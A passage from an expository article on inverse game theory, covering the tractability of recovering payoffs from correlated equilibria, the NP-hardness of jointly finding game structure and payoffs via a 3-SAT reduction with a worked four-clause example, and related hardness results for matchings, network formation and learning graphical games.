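| Drivers included | 0 users | 1 user | 2 users | 3 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | | |
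| First two | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | |
| All three | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

With 29 other drivers, the recursion computes 464 numbers, while the direct sum has more than half a billion terms.

The recursion that Kuleshov and Schrijvers print for the probability of L users is wrong. It adds up each driver's probability of being the only one on the road, then multiplies the sum by the probability of L − 1 users. With L = 1, the sum is already the right answer, 0.45, but multiplying it by P(0 users) = 0.20 gives 0.09. The theorem still holds, because Papadimitriou and Roughgarden had already observed that dynamic programming, the general method behind the driver-by-driver recursion, gives these probabilities.

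Now suppose a fourth driver always takes this road, A, although road B leads to the same place, and that the others take B whenever they don't take A. Write A₁ for the delay on road A with one driver on it, and so on. If the four drivers are in equilibrium, then

0.20 A₁ + 0.45 A₂ + 0.30 A₃ + 0.05 A₄ ≤ 0.05 B₁ + 0.30 B₂ + 0.45 B₃ + 0.20 B₄.

The toll planner can tighten this by using what is known about roads. If delay is proportional to the number of drivers, with α minutes per driver on A and β on B, the inequality becomes 2.2α ≤ 2.8β. Each driver on road A can then add at most 27% more delay than a driver on road B.

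The theorem doesn't address how large the program becomes in a city, where an action is a whole route and each pair of actions adds an inequality. A grid of ten blocks by ten has 184,756 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden require games of polynomial type, in which the number of actions is polynomial in the size of the description, and for network design they assume that the input lists the paths. In the inverse problem, the observer can avoid listing the unused routes, although Kuleshov and Schrijvers don't discuss this. For any proposed non-negative delays, a shortest-path algorithm finds the best alternative to the recommended route. If that alternative is no better, all the inequalities for that recommendation hold, and if it is better, the observer has found one that fails. The ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm for linear programs,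 needs only this test to solve the program.

### Logs of play and payoffs that aren't linear

An observer usually has a log of what people did rather than an exact distribution. A log of T joint actions is a mixture of T product distributions, each with weight 1/T and all its probability on one joint action. To compute a coefficient, the observer goes through the entries in which player i played a, checks which parameters counted and which would have counted under b, and averages the differences. This takes about T · d steps per pair of actions and only requires looking up single rows of the outcome matrix, so the summation property is unnecessary. The method works even for the game built on a logical formula, since checking one assignment is easy. Kuleshov and Schrijvers don't make this point, but it follows from the formula for the coefficients.

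The trouble is that the frequencies in a log are rarely an exact equilibrium, even if the players follow one. Take the equilibrium at the crossing in which each driver goes one time in six. In 360 encounters, the expected counts are 250 with both stopping, 50 with only the column driver going, 50 with only the row driver going and 10 crashes. Suppose the log shows 252, 49, 48 and 11. The row driver's inequalities are then

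48 · D_S + 11 · D_G ≥ 0 and 252 · D_S + 49 · D_G ≤ 0.

The true payoffs, D_S = 1 and D_G = −5, violate both because each count is off by just one or two encounters. Every solution except the trivial D_S = D_G = 0 has D_S negative and D_G positive, so the program would return payoffs under which the driver prefers to drive into other cars.

One remedy is to look for payoffs under which the players come close to equilibrium. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) minimize the total that players could gain by deviating from observed play. This loss is convex and splits into one best-response calculation per player. In a test on firms competing over quantities in a network, the method's estimates remained accurate with noisy and inconsistent data. Methods based on inverse variational inequalities, another way of writing the equilibrium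 conditions, produced degenerate estimates.

The outcome matrix can contain any real numbers, not only zeros and ones. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues write payoffs as weighted sums of known real-valued features, and the inequalities are still linear in the weights. The method does require payoffs to be linear in the unknown parameters.

Max-polymatrix games violate this, at least in their natural description. Each player plays against each of the others, as in a polymatrix game, but gets only the highest of the payoffs instead of their sum. Suppose action b is worth 0.8 against the observed play of two opponents. If action a's payoffs against them are (1, 0) or (0, 1), a is worth 1 and the player has no reason to switch to b. If they are (0.5, 0.5), the average of those two, a is worth only 0.5 and the player should switch. The payoffs consistent with the observed play therefore don't form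 a convex set, so no single linear program in these parameters can describe them.

Dai proved that max-polymatrix games nevertheless have the polynomial expectation property, which settles a question Papadimitriou and Roughgarden had left open about computing correlated equilibria of these games. For each opponent and action, the algorithm computes the probability that the payoff from that opponent playing that action is the highest. An observer who knew how all the payoffs rank could use the same probabilities as coefficients in the linear program, because the ranking determines which parameter each joint action selects. Without the ranking, there are too many possible orders to try one by one. This rules out the linear program as it stands, but it doesn't prove that the inverse problem is hard for these games.

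### Computing an equilibrium and explaining one

Recovering payoffs from a Nash equilibrium is much easier than computing a Nash equilibrium from payoffs. Even with only two players, computing one is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. PPAD is used here instead of NP-hardness because a Nash equilibrium always exists. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any PPAD-complete problem, including finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous function. According to *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026), even an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard to compute in polymatrix games where everyone has two actions and at most three neighbours. Each player in such a game has at most 12 payoff parameters, and an observer who sees the equilibrium can find values for them by solving two inequalities.

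The ease of finding payoffs that explain a Nash equilibrium is not evidence that people reach one. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden quote the computer scientist Kamal Jain: "If your PC cannot find it, then neither can the market." Kuleshov and Schrijvers likewise remark that Nash equilibrium may describe human behaviour badly because it is intractable to compute. Assuming only a correlated equilibrium avoids this objection in many games, but not all.

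Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed in 2008 how to compute a correlated equilibrium in all the classes in the table. The linear program for the probabilities has exponentially many unknowns but only about n · t² inequalities. Its dual, a companion program in which unknowns and inequalities swap roles, has few unknowns and exponentially many inequalities. The dual has no solution, because a correlated equilibrium always exists. Their algorithm runs the ellipsoid method on it anyway, which they call "ellipsoid against hope". For each candidate solution the method generates, the algorithm produces a product distribution that shows why the candidate fails. After polynomially many steps, a suitable mixture of these distributions is a correlated equilibrium. Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar later found a three-player game in which the algorithm can fail to find an exact equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown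 fixed the algorithm by using single joint actions instead of product distributions.

Finding the best correlated equilibrium, say the one with the highest total payoff, is harder than finding any single one. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that it is NP-hard for graphical games, even if each player has few neighbours, and for several of the other classes. In the inverse problem, by contrast, a short list of inequalities describes all the parameters that fit, so maximising or minimising any weighted sum of the parameters is as easy as finding one set that fits.

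All of this assumes games of polynomial type. In a polytope game, a player's strategy region can have exponentially many corners. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* proves that computing a correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-hard if the algorithm must list the equilibrium explicitly, using at most polynomially many joint strategies, and the permitted error is exponentially small. For errors that shrink only polynomially, the hardness proof relies on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which says roughly that a standard PPAD-hard problem stays hard when a solution may break a small fraction of its constraints. OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in September 2026, in a preprint cited by *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026), but *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* keeps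 the conjecture as an assumption until human experts have verified that proof.

*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) proves that correlated equilibria are also PPAD-complete to compute in generalized games, where one player's choice limits what the others may do. For games that unfold over several moves, such as poker, the complexity is only partly known. A strategy in such a game is a plan for every situation that might arise, and the number of plans can grow exponentially with the game tree. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a correlated equilibrium over such plans is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. Its proof that the problem is equally hard covers only the case where the answer must stay within certain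 limits on the number of joint plans. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) still lists the general case as open in its table of known results.

The inverse problem appears to remain easy in polytope games if the observer has an equilibrium as an explicit list of joint strategies and the payoffs are linear in the unknown parameters. For any proposed parameters, the observer can find a player's best alternative to a recommended strategy by solving a linear program over that player's region. The observer can then look for violated inequalities in the same way as with routes through a city, without listing the region's corners.

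## Why finding payoffs and structure together is NP-hard

The linear program requires the outcome matrices, which are often unknown. Someone studying a market may know every firm's prices but not which firms react to each other. Kuleshov and Schrijvers call the problem of finding both the payoffs and the structure Inverse-Game.

In Inverse-Game, the observer again sees L games among the same players, with a correlated equilibrium for each, but now has a list of p candidate structures instead of one known structure per game. Each candidate includes an outcome matrix for every player. The observer must pick one candidate for each game and one list of parameters for each player so that every observed distribution is a correlated equilibrium of its game, or report that no combination works. A player's parameters are the same in every game, but the structure can vary between games.

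Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove (Theorem 5.1) that Inverse-Game is NP-hard for graphical games under the non-indifference condition, although the corresponding instances of Inverse-Utility, where the observer knows the graphs, are easy. Their reduction from 3-SAT turns a formula into a set of observed games, and some choice of graphs and payoffs explains the play if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

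### From a formula to a set of games

The construction is easier to follow as a story. A lobbyist supports every bill before a council and talks to exactly one member before each vote. A journalist has narrowed the member down to three suspects for each vote. Members don't care how they vote unless the lobbyist has talked to them. After a talk, some members always want to please the lobbyist by voting yes, and the rest always want to annoy the lobbyist by voting no. The journalist has the full voting record and wants to work out whom the lobbyist talked to before each vote and which members want to please the lobbyist.

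For a formula with m clauses and n variables, Kuleshov and Schrijvers construct m games, one per clause, all with the same n + 1 players. Player 0, the lobbyist, has only one action. Each variable x_i has a player i with two actions, T and F (yes and no in the story). Each game has three candidate graphs, each with a single edge joining player 0 to one of the three players whose variables appear in the clause.

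Player i has four parameters: the payoffs from T and F without the edge, and the payoffs from T and F with it. Player 0 always does the same thing, so the edge merely switches player i from one pair of payoffs to the other. Only two differences affect what player i does:

- D_i, the payoff from T minus the payoff from F without the edge
- E_i, the payoff from T minus the payoff from F with the edge.

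The observed play encodes the formula. If a clause contains x_i, player i plays T in that clause's game, and if it contains ¬x_i ("not x_i"), player i plays F. Among the games whose clauses don't mention the variable, player i plays T in an arbitrary one and F in the rest.

This last rule needs at least two such games for each player, so every variable has to be missing from at least two clauses. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show that we can assume this without loss of generality. If a variable appears in every clause, fixing it as true or false leaves a formula with at most two literals per clause, which can be solved in polynomial time. If a variable is missing from only one clause, they duplicate that clause. Adding two clauses made up of six new variables would be simpler, because these clauses can always be satisfied and every old variable is missing from both.

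The finished instance consists of m(n + 1) observed actions and 3m small graphs, so a computer can write it down in polynomial time.

### The proof

In the games whose clauses don't mention x_i, no candidate graph gives player i the edge, so D_i alone determines what player i prefers. Player i plays T in one of these games, which requires D_i ≥ 0, and F in another, which requires D_i ≤ 0. Therefore D_i = 0, and player i is indifferent whenever it lacks the edge.

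The non-indifference condition requires a player's own action to affect their payoff in at least one case. The action has no effect without the edge, so it must have one when the edge is present, which means E_i can't be zero.

Suppose the observer gives player i the edge in a game whose clause contains x_i. Player i plays T there, so E_i ≥ 0, and since E_i isn't zero, it must be positive. If the clause contains ¬x_i instead, player i plays F and E_i must be negative. E_i can't be both positive and negative, so the observer can't give player i the edge in one game of each kind.

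If some choice of graphs and payoffs explains all the play, then the formula is satisfiable. We set x_i to true if E_i is positive and to false if E_i is negative. In every game, one of the three players has the edge, and the sign of that player's E_i makes the player's literal (the variable or negated variable in the clause) true, so every clause is true.

Conversely, suppose an assignment satisfies the formula. If x_i is true, set player i's payoff for T with the edge to 1 and its other three parameters to 0. If x_i is false, do the same with F. In each game, give the edge to a player whose literal is true. That player plays the action it strictly prefers, the other players are indifferent, and player 0 has no choice to make. All the observed play is therefore in equilibrium, and every E_i is 1 or −1, as the non-indifference condition requires. The parameters of each of these players sum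 to 1, so the solution also satisfies the weaker normalization.

An algorithm for Inverse-Game would therefore decide whether any 3-SAT formula is satisfiable. (Kuleshov and Schrijvers switch signs partway through the printed proof. They state the general equilibrium constraint correctly but reverse the inequalities when they apply it to particular games. The argument survives because it treats T and F symmetrically.)

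### An example with four clauses

Take the formula with the clauses

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃), (¬x₁ or x₄ or x₅), (¬x₂ or ¬x₄ or x₆), (¬x₃ or ¬x₅ or ¬x₆).

The construction has four games and six players, not counting player 0. Every variable appears in two clauses and is missing from two, the minimum the construction needs. The table shows the observed play, and bold marks the three players who might have the edge.

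| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 | Player 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | **T** | **T** | **T** | T | T | T |
| Game 2 | **F** | T | T | **T** | **T** | F |
| Game 3 | T | **F** | F | **F** | F | **T** |
| Game 4 | F | F | **F** | F | **F** | **F** |

For example, player 1 certainly lacks the edge in games 3 and 4 and plays T in one and F in the other, so D₁ = 0. If the observer gives player 1 the edge in game 1, E₁ must be positive. Giving player 1 the edge in game 2 would require E₁ to be negative, so no payoffs fit if player 1 has the edge in both games.

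The observer chooses one of three graphs for each of four games, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible structures. Each pair of clauses in this formula shares exactly one variable, with opposite signs, so a choice fails exactly when two games give the edge to the same player.

For each player, nine choices give it the edge in both of its games, because each of the other two games can have any of three graphs. That makes 54 for six players, but it counts three choices twice, those in which two players each have the edge in two games, such as player 1 in games 1 and 2 and player 6 in games 3 and 4. So 51 choices fail, and the observer can rationalize the remaining 30.

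In one of the 30, the edge goes to player 1 in game 1, player 4 in game 2, player 6 in game 3 and player 3 in game 4. Then E₁, E₄ and E₆ are positive and E₃ is negative. The corresponding assignment makes x₁, x₄ and x₆ true and x₃ false. This satisfies all four clauses for any values of x₂ and x₅.

An observer who already knows the graphs has little work to do, because each player has only two differences and a handful of inequalities. In this example, the graphs show at a glance whether any player has the edge twice. An observer who doesn't know the graphs could try all 81 choices, but a formula with 100 clauses has 3¹⁰⁰ choices, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Cleverer methods can skip most of these, but if P and NP differ, none of them always finishes in polynomial time.

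The example also shows a problem with the wording of the non-indifference condition. Kuleshov and Schrijvers state it in terms of the payoffs u_i = O_i v_i, which depend on the structure of a particular game. If the condition had to hold separately in every game, no instance of their construction would have a solution, because each player lacks the edge in at least two games and is indifferent in those games.

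Requiring the condition to hold in at least one of the chosen games doesn't work either. In the choice above, players 2 and 5 never get the edge, so they are indifferent in all four games. The same happens to two players in each of the 30 choices, since four games have only four edges in total. The proof works only if the condition applies to the parameter vector v_i. Two parameters that differ only in the player's own action must have different values, even if the situation they describe never arises. Player 0 has to be exempt because it has only one action.

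### Where the hardness comes from

These instances are hard only if the payoffs stay the same across games and each game has its own structure. If player 1 could have new payoffs in every game, the observer could handle each game separately and would need to check only 3m graphs. If all the games had to share one candidate structure, the observer could try the p candidates in turn.

The ban on indifference is just as necessary. Without it, constant payoffs would explain the play under any choice of graphs, even with the sum-to-1 normalization, so all 81 choices in the example would pass.

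Lengthening the candidate lists can make the problem easier. Suppose the observer adds a fourth candidate to every game, a graph with no edges. Every instance then has an easy solution, which is to choose the empty graph each time, set every D_i to zero and give each E_i any nonzero value. All the players are indifferent in all the games, and the nonzero E_i is never used. The journalist's task is hard only because the journalist is sure that the lobbyist talked to one of three particular people before each vote.

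Each observed equilibrium in the proof puts all its probability on one joint action, so it is a pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomizes. The proof therefore also applies when the observed equilibria are required to be Nash, and the hardness does not depend on correlation between the players. There is no real strategic interaction either, because the only neighbour a player can have is player 0, who makes no choices. Each player is a single decision-maker who might be in either of two situations, and the observer must work out which. The clauses connect these questions because one of three players must have the edge to player 0 in each game.

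Two further results follow from the algorithm for known structure, although Kuleshov and Schrijvers don't state them. The first is that the hardness requires the number of games to grow, and a long list of candidates for a single game isn't enough to cause it. With L games and p candidates for each, there are p^L ways to choose the structures. For each choice, finding the payoffs is an Inverse-Utility problem. A player with d parameters needs fewer than d² linear programs, one for each ordered pair of parameters that the non-indifference condition might require to differ. If L is fixed, p^L is polynomial in p, so the search needs only polynomially many linear programs. Two games with 50 candidates each give 2,500 combinations, which a computer can easily check, while forty games with three candidates each give about 12 billion billion.

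The second result is that the decision version of the problem is in NP for graphical games. This version asks only whether some choice of graphs and payoffs explains the play. A list of the chosen graphs is enough evidence, because a computer can solve the remaining linear programs in polynomial time. *On the NP-completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* uses the same guess-and-check argument for a different problem. In that problem, two players share a known payoff, and the question is whether some joint strategy earns them at least 1 on average. The paper also proves hardness by a reduction from 3-SAT, but for a problem where the strategies are unknown rather than the graphs.

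The decision version of Inverse-Game for graphical games is NP-hard and in NP, so it is NP-complete. It is therefore as hard as 3-SAT but no harder, up to a polynomial amount of extra work. In practice, an observer could give each candidate structure a 0-1 variable and pass the problem to an integer-programming solver. Such solvers have no polynomial-time guarantee, but they often handle large problems.

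### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about graphical games. It also applies to hypergraphical games, which include them, and to any problem that allows all succinct games. The proof doesn't settle whether hidden structure makes the problem hard in other classes, such as congestion games or scheduling games, where the search might be much easier.

The proof also doesn't show whether the problem stays hard when each game has fewer candidate graphs. With two candidates per game, the same construction would encode formulas with two options per clause, which can be solved in polynomial time. The problem could still be hard for other graphical games with two candidates, because their players may have more actions and payoffs that depend on each other's actions.

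NP-hardness is also a worst-case result, and many instances from this construction are easy. In the four-clause example, each clause is false under 8 of the 64 possible assignments. No two clauses can be false together, because in each pair one clause contains a variable and the other contains its negation. So 32 assignments satisfy the formula, and a random guess would succeed half the time. The theorem does not establish how often real data would resemble the difficult formulas.

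The theorem concerns exact equilibria, not approximate ones. Suppose the observer accepts payoffs under which a player could gain up to a small amount ε by switching. If preferences can be arbitrarily weak, the problem becomes trivial, because setting every D_i to 0 and every E_i to ε means that no player can gain more than ε, whatever graphs are chosen. The non-indifference condition still holds, although these payoffs explain very little.

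The problem is still NP-hard with a tolerance ε below 1 if the observer also requires each player to have some payoff difference of at least 1. The games in which player i certainly lacks the edge still keep D_i between −ε and ε, so E_i must be at least 1 or at most −1. A player who has the edge and plays T then needs E_i ≥ 1, and one who plays F needs E_i ≤ −1. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

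Explaining most of the games in these instances is easier than explaining all of them. If each clause contains three different variables, a random assignment makes each clause true with probability 7/8. Some assignment therefore makes at least 7/8 of the clauses true, and standard methods find one in polynomial time. The payoffs and graphs from the second half of the proof then explain at least that share of the games. It is unclear whether the same is possible for other instances of Inverse-Game. A later section discusses how noise in the players' choices changes the problem for this family of games.

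### How later papers describe the result

Wu and colleagues write that computing utilities from a set of correlated equilibria is "NP-Hard, unless the game is known to have special structures". This is misleading because every hard instance in the proof has a very special structure, a graph with a single edge. The observer knows that the graph has one edge but not where it is. The sentence also omits the choice of a structure for each game, which is what makes the problem hard.

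In their abstract, Wu and colleagues list the result among findings of "computational hardness" for Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Kuleshov and Schrijvers's construction has no leader or follower. More importantly, the theorem doesn't apply to the problem Wu and colleagues solve, because they represent the follower's payoffs as a table with a separate unknown number in each cell, which leaves no hidden structure to find. They also cite results on how many responses a leader may need to observe when the follower is perfectly rational, and these motivate their work better.

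*Blind Inverse Game Theory* is less accurate still. It lists Kuleshov and Schrijvers among the approaches that assume a Nash equilibrium and says these "often struggle with non-uniqueness and computational intractability". Kuleshov and Schrijvers start from correlated equilibria, and their method is tractable when the structure is known, though the complaint about non-uniqueness is fair. The paper's own model assumes a known feature map, a rule that turns each joint action into a list of numbers whose weighted sum is the payoff. This map serves the same purpose as the outcome matrix, so the model also has known structure, and the hardness theorem is no reason to prefer it to Kuleshov and Schrijvers' method.

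The summary in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* is much better because it mentions both the linear programs and the need for restrictions on structure. It leaves out the hardness theorem, but a reader would correctly conclude that the computation is feasible when the structure is available. *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games* (2022) mentions only the positive result, which it describes as an inverse-optimization approach to finding utilities from a correlated equilibrium.

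In a table comparing earlier methods, Goktas and colleagues give Kuleshov and Schrijvers a tick for polynomial time, whereas Wu and colleagues use the shorthand "NP-hard". The two labels refer to different problems. The tick is right for Inverse-Utility in games with the summation property, and "NP-hard" is right for Inverse-Game. Kuleshov and Schrijvers distinguish the two problems in consecutive sentences of their abstract.

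Other recent papers justify new methods without appealing to NP-hardness. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that earlier work often assumes equilibrium play and relies on a fixed set of data, which may not contain enough information to determine what the players want. Liao and colleagues similarly note that many reward functions fit the same behaviour and that the data may not cover every situation. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026) call underdetermination a well-known limitation of inverse game theory, with constant payoffs as the extreme case. When the structure is known, these problems are stronger reasons for a new method than NP-hardness, because a faster computer wouldn't help with any of them.

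The word "structure" has two senses here. Alanqary and colleagues assume a moderator who knows the "game structure", meaning the number of players and the actions available to each. The observer in Inverse-Game knows this too. In the hardness theorem, "structure" means the rule that links parameters to joint actions. Alanqary and colleagues give every joint action its own payoff for each player, so in their setting this rule is known from the start.

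## Hidden structure in matchings, networks and sparse games

Computer scientists and economists had already found NP-complete inverse problems before Kuleshov and Schrijvers took up the subject. In most of these, the observer knows exactly how payoffs depend on outcomes and doesn't have to guess a graph. The problems are hard because they involve conditions with an "or", which a linear program can't express.

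### Matchings that should all be stable

Suppose each of several hospitals takes one intern. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair, meaning an intern and a hospital that would both rather have each other than their current partners. Kalyanaraman and Umans (2008), in *The Complexity of Rationalizing Matchings*, considered an observer who sees several matchings of the same two groups and wants to find a strict ranking for each participant that makes every matching stable. They treat the participants as types rather than individuals, so the same intern can appear in several matchings.

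One matching is easy to explain, because everyone can rank their partner first. Two are also easy, because the interns can rank their partners from the first matching at the top, and the hospitals can do the same with the second. In each matching, everyone on one side then has their top choice and no reason to switch.

With more matchings, there may be no preferences that explain them all. Suppose the observer sees all six possible matchings of three interns, Ann, Ben and Cal, to three hospitals. In two of these, Ann and Ben swap hospitals X and Y while Cal stays put. If Ann and Ben both preferred X to Y, X would have to prefer Ann to Ben in one matching and Ben to Ann in the other, since otherwise X and the intern at Y would block. X can't do both, and the same argument rules out both preferring Y, so Ann and Ben must rank X and Y in opposite orders. The same is true of the other two pairs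 of interns, but there are only two ways to rank X and Y, so at least two of the three interns must agree.

Kalyanaraman and Umans use more elaborate swaps of this kind to encode logical formulas, with an intern's ranking of two hospitals representing the truth value of a variable. They prove that deciding whether suitable rankings exist is NP-complete. Every condition has the form "this intern would refuse or this hospital would refuse". An observer who knew which one would refuse in each case would only need to check that nobody's preferences form a cycle.

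Allowing approximate explanations makes the problem only partly easier. One goal is to make as many of the observed matchings stable as possible, but getting within some constant factor of the maximum is NP-hard. Another is to maximize the number of non-blocking pairs among those who are partners in at least one matching. This is also hard beyond some constant, but reaching 3/4 of the maximum is easy. If everyone ranks their observed partners at random, two people who aren't matched to each other block only when each prefers the other to their current partner, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A deterministic version achieves the same ratio. A high score can still be misleading, because a single blocking pair makes a matching unstable.

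If hospitals can take several interns, they have to rank sets of interns, and a complete ranking may be exponentially long, so the problem is probably not even in NP. With any fixed cap on the number of interns per hospital, the problem is NP-complete again.

### Prices and values in a network

Kalyanaraman and Umans (2009), in *The Complexity of Rationalizing Network Formation*, studied a model by the economists Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky in which people decide whom to link to. Person i gets

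Σ w(i, j) · f(distance from i to j) − the prices of i's links,

where w(i, j) is how much i values a connection to j, and f falls or stays level as the distance grows. A network is stable if neither end of an existing link would gain by cutting it and at least one end of every missing link would not gain by adding it. The observer sees several stable networks among the same people.

If only the prices are unknown, the problem is easy. Suppose a link would be worth 5 to Ann and 3 to Ben. If the link exists, its price is at most 3, because otherwise Ben would cut it. If it is missing, the price is at least 3, because at any lower price both would want it. Each network gives one bound on each link's price, and the observer can deal with each link separately. When no price satisfies all the bounds, the observer can still easily find one that satisfies as many as possible.

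If the prices are known and the values w(i, j) are not, the problem is NP-complete. A missing link between Ann and Ben means that Ann's gain from it or Ben's would be at most the price, and these gains are sums of different unknown numbers. When only the prices are unknown, the gains are known numbers, so a condition such as "the price is at least 5 or at least 3" simplifies to "the price is at least 3". The hard instances in the proof need only one link that is sometimes present and sometimes absent.

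Such problems generally take the form of a list of conditions, each with a choice of linear inequalities to satisfy. Kalyanaraman and Umans argue that this form, called inequality satisfiability, captures rationalization problems more generally. Inverse-Game also fits this form, because each candidate graph has its own set of inequalities.

Here even beating a trivial approximation is hard. Setting every value to zero explains the missing links, and setting every value extremely high explains the existing ones, so one of the two always explains at least half as many links and non-links as the best possible values do. Kalyanaraman and Umans prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P equals NP. Their result holds even when some choice of values explains nearly all the links and non-links, but it doesn't cover cases where some choice explains all of them. Approximation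 is easier for the graphical games from the 3-SAT reduction, where an observer can efficiently explain 7/8 of the games.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers summarize this work as showing that attributes local to a player can be rationalized while more global ones cannot, and they compare this to their own contrast between payoffs and structure. "Cannot" is too strong, because the global attributes are only hard to find. The comparison is also loose, because the values w(i, j) are payoff parameters and the rule that turns them into payoffs is known, so the structure is known in Kuleshov and Schrijvers' sense.

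The problem is still hard because the model doesn't use correlated equilibrium, which requires every player's inequality to hold. A missing link requires only one of two inequalities to hold. If the observer also knew who had turned down each missing link, they could find the values by solving a linear program.

### When unobserved play counts as evidence

A similar "or" appears in ordinary games if the observer treats the absence of a joint action from the data as evidence that it is not an equilibrium. Galambos (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability*, considers players whose available actions vary from one occasion to another. The observer looks for a ranking of the joint actions for each player that makes the observed choices exactly the pure Nash equilibria.

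In an example from the paper, the row player can have actions U and D, and the column player L, M and R.

| Row's actions | Column's actions | Observed play |
|---|---|---|
| U, D | L, M | (D, L) |
| U, D | M, R | (U, R) |
| U | L, M | (U, M) |
| D | M, R | (D, M) |

The third game shows that the column player prefers M to L when the row player plays U, and the fourth shows that the column player prefers M to R when the row player plays D. If the row player finds (U, M) at least as good as (D, M), then (U, M) is an equilibrium of the first game, but nobody played it there. If the row player finds (D, M) at least as good as (U, M), then (D, M) is an equilibrium of the second game, and nobody played it there either. So no rankings are consistent with the observed play.

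If the observed choices only have to be among the equilibria, many rankings fit this record. Galambos (2018) points out in *Descriptive Complexity and Revealed Preference Theory* that this version has a polynomial-time test in general. The exact version, in which the observed choices must be all of the equilibria, is NP-complete even with two players. At least one player must then have a reason to deviate from each joint action the players never chose, but the record doesn't show which player, or what that player would have done instead.

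One advantage of exactness is that it rules out total indifference without any extra condition, since constant payoffs would make every joint action an equilibrium, including those nobody played.

The exact version becomes easy if the observer also sees, for every game and every joint action in it, what each player would choose with the others' actions held fixed. In the example, the missing observation is what the row player does when the column player can only play M.

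These results establish one version of the claim that recovering utilities is NP-hard, but Kuleshov and Schrijvers proved a different version. Their Inverse-Utility problem requires only that the observed play be an equilibrium, and it allows other equilibria. That is usually the sensible requirement. For example, a planner who sees drivers settle into one pattern of routes has little reason to think that no other pattern could have been stable.

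The strong axiom of revealed preference is a simple test of a single buyer's consistency. It checks that the buyer's choices never imply a cycle of preferences. Galambos shows that, unless P equals NP, exact Nash rationalizability has no comparable axiom, meaning that no condition in first-order logic can characterize it, even with an added operator for following chains of preferences.

A related problem arises with households, because a shop's records show what a couple bought but not who consumed it. Talla Nobibon, Cherchye and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed preference tests of collectively rational consumption behavior*, ask whether the purchases can be divided so that each of two people is a consistent buyer. This problem is NP-complete when the division is hidden, but when the division is known, the test takes time proportional to the square of the number of observations.

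They nevertheless solve it exactly for up to about 100–150 observations with integer programming, and use heuristics for larger data sets. If the observer knows nothing about the division, most data sets pass, so a pass means little. Smeulders, Crama and Spieksma (2019), in *Revealed preference theory*, survey the complexity of such tests and the algorithms for them.

### Learning one game from many votes

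NP-hardness only means that some records are hard to explain, and the voting history of a legislature may be much easier. Honorio and Ortiz, in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (2012), proposed learning both the graph and the payoffs from such records. They assume that people play one game many times, with some noise.

Their model is the linear influence game, in which each player chooses −1 or +1, say a vote against or for a bill. Player i's payoff is

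x_i · (Σ w_ij x_j − b_i),

where x_i is i's vote, w_ij is the influence of player j on player i, and b_i is a threshold. A positive w_ij means that i likes to vote with j, a negative one that i likes to vote against j, and zero that the graph has no link from j to i.

Ghoshal and Honorio (2017), in *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, worked out how many observations such a method needs. They assume that at most k others influence each player, that every joint action can occur, and that each pure Nash equilibrium is more likely than any joint action that isn't one. The noise in the observations can take several forms. In the global model, a sample is an equilibrium with some fixed probability and otherwise a random non-equilibrium joint action. In the local model, each player's action in an equilibrium flips independently with probability below 1/2.

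The method uses logistic regression to predict each player's action from everyone else's, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. It does not search through sets of possible neighbours or compute an equilibrium.

*Learning Sparse Polymatrix Games in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2017) extended this to polymatrix games with more than two actions. Its penalty removes all the payoffs for a pair of players together. In the table, n is the number of players, t the largest number of actions and k the largest number of neighbours. Up to a constant factor, O marks a number of samples that is enough, and Ω marks a number that every method needs.

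| | Linear influence games | Polymatrix games |
|---|---|---|
| Required noise | Every joint action possible, equilibria likelier than the rest | Equilibria likelier than the rest |
| Required margin | Every player's payoff is positive in every equilibrium | None for approximate recovery |
| Enough samples | O(k² log n) or O(k⁴ log n) | O(t⁴k⁴ log(nk)) |
| Necessary samples | Ω(k log n) | Ω(k log(nt)) |
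| Stated result | The set of pure equilibria | The approximate equilibria, or the exact ones with a margin |

The number of players matters little, because log n only doubles when n grows from 100 to 10,000 players. For linear influence games, the larger bound applies under global noise when a fixed share of the samples are equilibria. The smaller bound applies when equilibria are barely more common than they would be by chance, or under local noise when there are few equilibria.

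The method needs fewer samples when signals are weaker because it depends on variety in the observed joint actions. As the noise disappears, the data repeat the same few joint actions, and the number of samples needed goes to infinity. Similarly, a record of drivers who always obey the traffic light is uninformative because it shows so little variety.

### What the samples recover

Even unlimited data may not reveal the graph. Suppose senators 1 and 2 each like to vote with the other, and senator 3 likes to vote with senator 1. The pure equilibria are the two unanimous votes. If senator 3 likes to vote with senator 2 instead, the equilibria are the same. Under global noise, the probability of each outcome depends only on which outcomes are equilibria, so no number of votes would show whether senator 3 likes to vote with senator 1 or senator 2.

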